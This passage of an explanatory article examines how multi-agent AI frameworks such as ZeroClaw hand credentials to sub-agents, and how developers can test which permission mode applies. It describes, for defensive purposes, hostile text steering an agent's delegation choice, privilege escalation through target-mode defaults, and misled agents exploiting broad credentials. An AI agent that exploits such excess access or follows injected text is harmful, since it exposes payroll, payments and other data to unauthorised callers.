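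The protocol's partial protection against stolen tokens applies only to servers that follow its authorization rules, which are optional. H. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 7,973 live servers that agents could reach over a network and found that more than 40% offered their tools without any authentication, according to Dantuluri and Sundi.

Dantuluri and Sundi also measured how much an attacker could do through a compromised sub-agent. They created an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource, and generated 2,000 random delegations. With one shared credential, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in every delegation. They added a *broker*, a program between the agents and their tools that issues each sub-agent a token for its own task and checks every call. With the broker, the sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions.

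The size of this reduction is little guide to real systems, because the first figure is the number of actions the researchers put into the environment and the second is the average number their random tasks required. They acknowledge this and put more weight on how the figures would change as a company adds systems. A shared credential would cover more of them, while a token for one task would still cover only that task. This follows from the broker's design, and the experiment confirms that their code implements that design.

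The experiment used no language model, and the researchers, whose employer sells such controls, have not connected the broker to any of the four frameworks or published its code. But they measured a permission check at about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, so computing time is a poor reason to leave such checks out, although somebody still has to decide what each token should permit.

### ZeroClaw's two ways to hand over work

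ZeroClaw, a program for running agents, uses both modes. As of June 2026, ZeroClaw's *Delegation & SubAgents* described two tools with which an agent can pass on work:

| | spawn_subagent | delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A temporary copy of the same agent | Another agent that the operator has configured |
| Identity | The parent's | The target agent's |
| Permissions | All of the parent's | The target agent's own |
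| Extra conditions | None | The operator must allow delegation, and both agents must share a risk profile |
| Further delegation | A child cannot start children | Up to three levels by default |

An agent can use either tool only if the operator's rules permit that tool. A *risk profile* is a named set of such rules.

ZeroClaw forbids delegation by default. An agent that tries it gets an error message with the name of the setting to change. Even after the operator allows delegation, an agent with a "hardened" profile cannot pass work to one with a "permissive" profile. This prevents the most obvious form of escalation, in which a restricted agent asks a less restricted one to act for it. But each agent has its own setting for whose memories it may read, so the target agent may have access to memories that the caller does not.

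In ZeroClaw, temporary child agents inherit all of their parent's permissions. The program contains code that could give a child fewer permissions than its parent and reject any attempt to give it more. However, both parts of the program that start children use full inheritance, and operators have no setting to change this. Parent and child count toward the same limits on actions per hour and cost per day, so an agent can't get around those limits by starting children.

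The agent's model chooses between the two tools. According to ZeroClaw, the wording of a user's request can influence this choice but does not determine it. Both that wording and hostile text in a document may therefore affect whose identity the work runs under. An operator who wants only one mode can remove the other mode's tool from the agent's list.

### Why a wrong default goes unnoticed

Suppose the clerk's company installs the finance agent without setting a mode. A developer tests it by asking for a summary of an invoice, and the test succeeds. It would have succeeded in every mode, because the clerk's assistant and the finance agent are both allowed to read invoices, so the developer still doesn't know whose permissions the agent uses.

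If an agent's effective permissions don't include an action that its task needs, a resource refuses the request and somebody sees an error. Errors don't reveal excess permissions, because every legitimate request still succeeds.

The two possible defaults grant different kinds of excess access. If the finance agent uses the caller's credentials by default, it can reach support tickets and external mail that its job does not require, and anyone who misleads or takes over the agent can exploit that access.

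A target-mode default may let any caller obtain payroll records or payments through the agent. This is privilege escalation, and callers with the fewest permissions of their own gain the most from it.

A developer can find out which mode applies by trying two actions that only one of the parties may perform:

| Read payroll | Read support tickets | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Accepted | Caller |
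| Accepted | Refused | Target |
| Accepted | Accepted | Union, or a choice that the model makes for each call |
| Refused | Refused | Intersection, or a fixed choice of credential for each tool |

A test payment can help with the last row. An intersection refuses the payment, while a fixed choice may accept it under the finance agent's own credential. The developer should make these calls from a script, as *Ring-0 by Default* did in some of its tests, because a model might decline to request payroll records and the developer would then not discover that the database would have supplied them. It makes sense to repeat the test after an upgrade, since the default may have changed.

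### Refusing to run until somebody chooses

A framework could have no default and require someone to specify a mode before an agent starts. Leaving it out would then cause an error during installation, when a developer is there to fix it. None of the four databases in the first table works this way. ZeroClaw's delegation tool comes close because it stays disabled until the operator allows it, but the operator then only permits or forbids target mode and does not choose between modes.

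Requiring developers to choose a setting does not ensure that they think about it. A developer who only wants to try out a framework may copy the first value that makes the error go away. The union of the caller's and the agent's permissions would be especially tempting, because it causes the fewest refusals later.

Permissions that an operator fixes in advance for each role may not suit agents that are started by other agents. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which proposes an architecture for software built from agents, points out that a parent agent may decide on a child's task only while the parent is running. It recommends that the program coordinating the agents check each permission request against the task and the limits on the agent's behaviour.

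The framework could instead ask the user about every new child agent, but a job that starts twenty of them would produce twenty questions. Supabase has warned that people tire of approving tool calls. If the parent's model answered the questions, hostile text could influence its answers.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests giving agents standing permissions by default for routine tasks that are not critical and are easy to reverse, and reserving strict treatment for tasks where mistakes would be serious. Whether an agent qualifies would depend on attributes that others can verify, such as membership of an organisation, a safety certification or a good reputation score. An agent that delegates part of its task would still have to limit the permissions it passes on to those that part requires.

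This would mean fewer questions, but a task can look safer than it is. Summarising an invoice seems routine and changes nothing, yet in the worked example it exposed support tickets or payroll. Nobody can reverse a leak. A framework that classifies tasks this way should also consider everything the agent's credential permits, because a misled agent can use all of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends checking authority again at every privileged action, particularly after a delay, a retry or a handover. That would catch permissions that have lapsed, but not permissions that were too broad from the start.

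Requiring a mode is most justified when the target agent has its own account. The finance agent could use either its own credentials or the caller's, and the person who sets it up can record the choice in one line of its definition, as developers do for stored routines.

A temporary child agent usually has no permissions of its own, so it can only use its caller's, and requiring somebody to state whose permissions it uses would add nothing. A framework could instead require a limit on how many of the caller's permissions the child receives, and let the operator write that limit once for each kind of child. Cai and colleagues proposed setting this limit by role.

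If a framework with many users suddenly refused to run agents without a stated credential mode, it would stop agents already in use. It could first list those agents and warn their operators, then require a stated mode only for new agents. Existing agents would keep the old default until somebody reviewed them.
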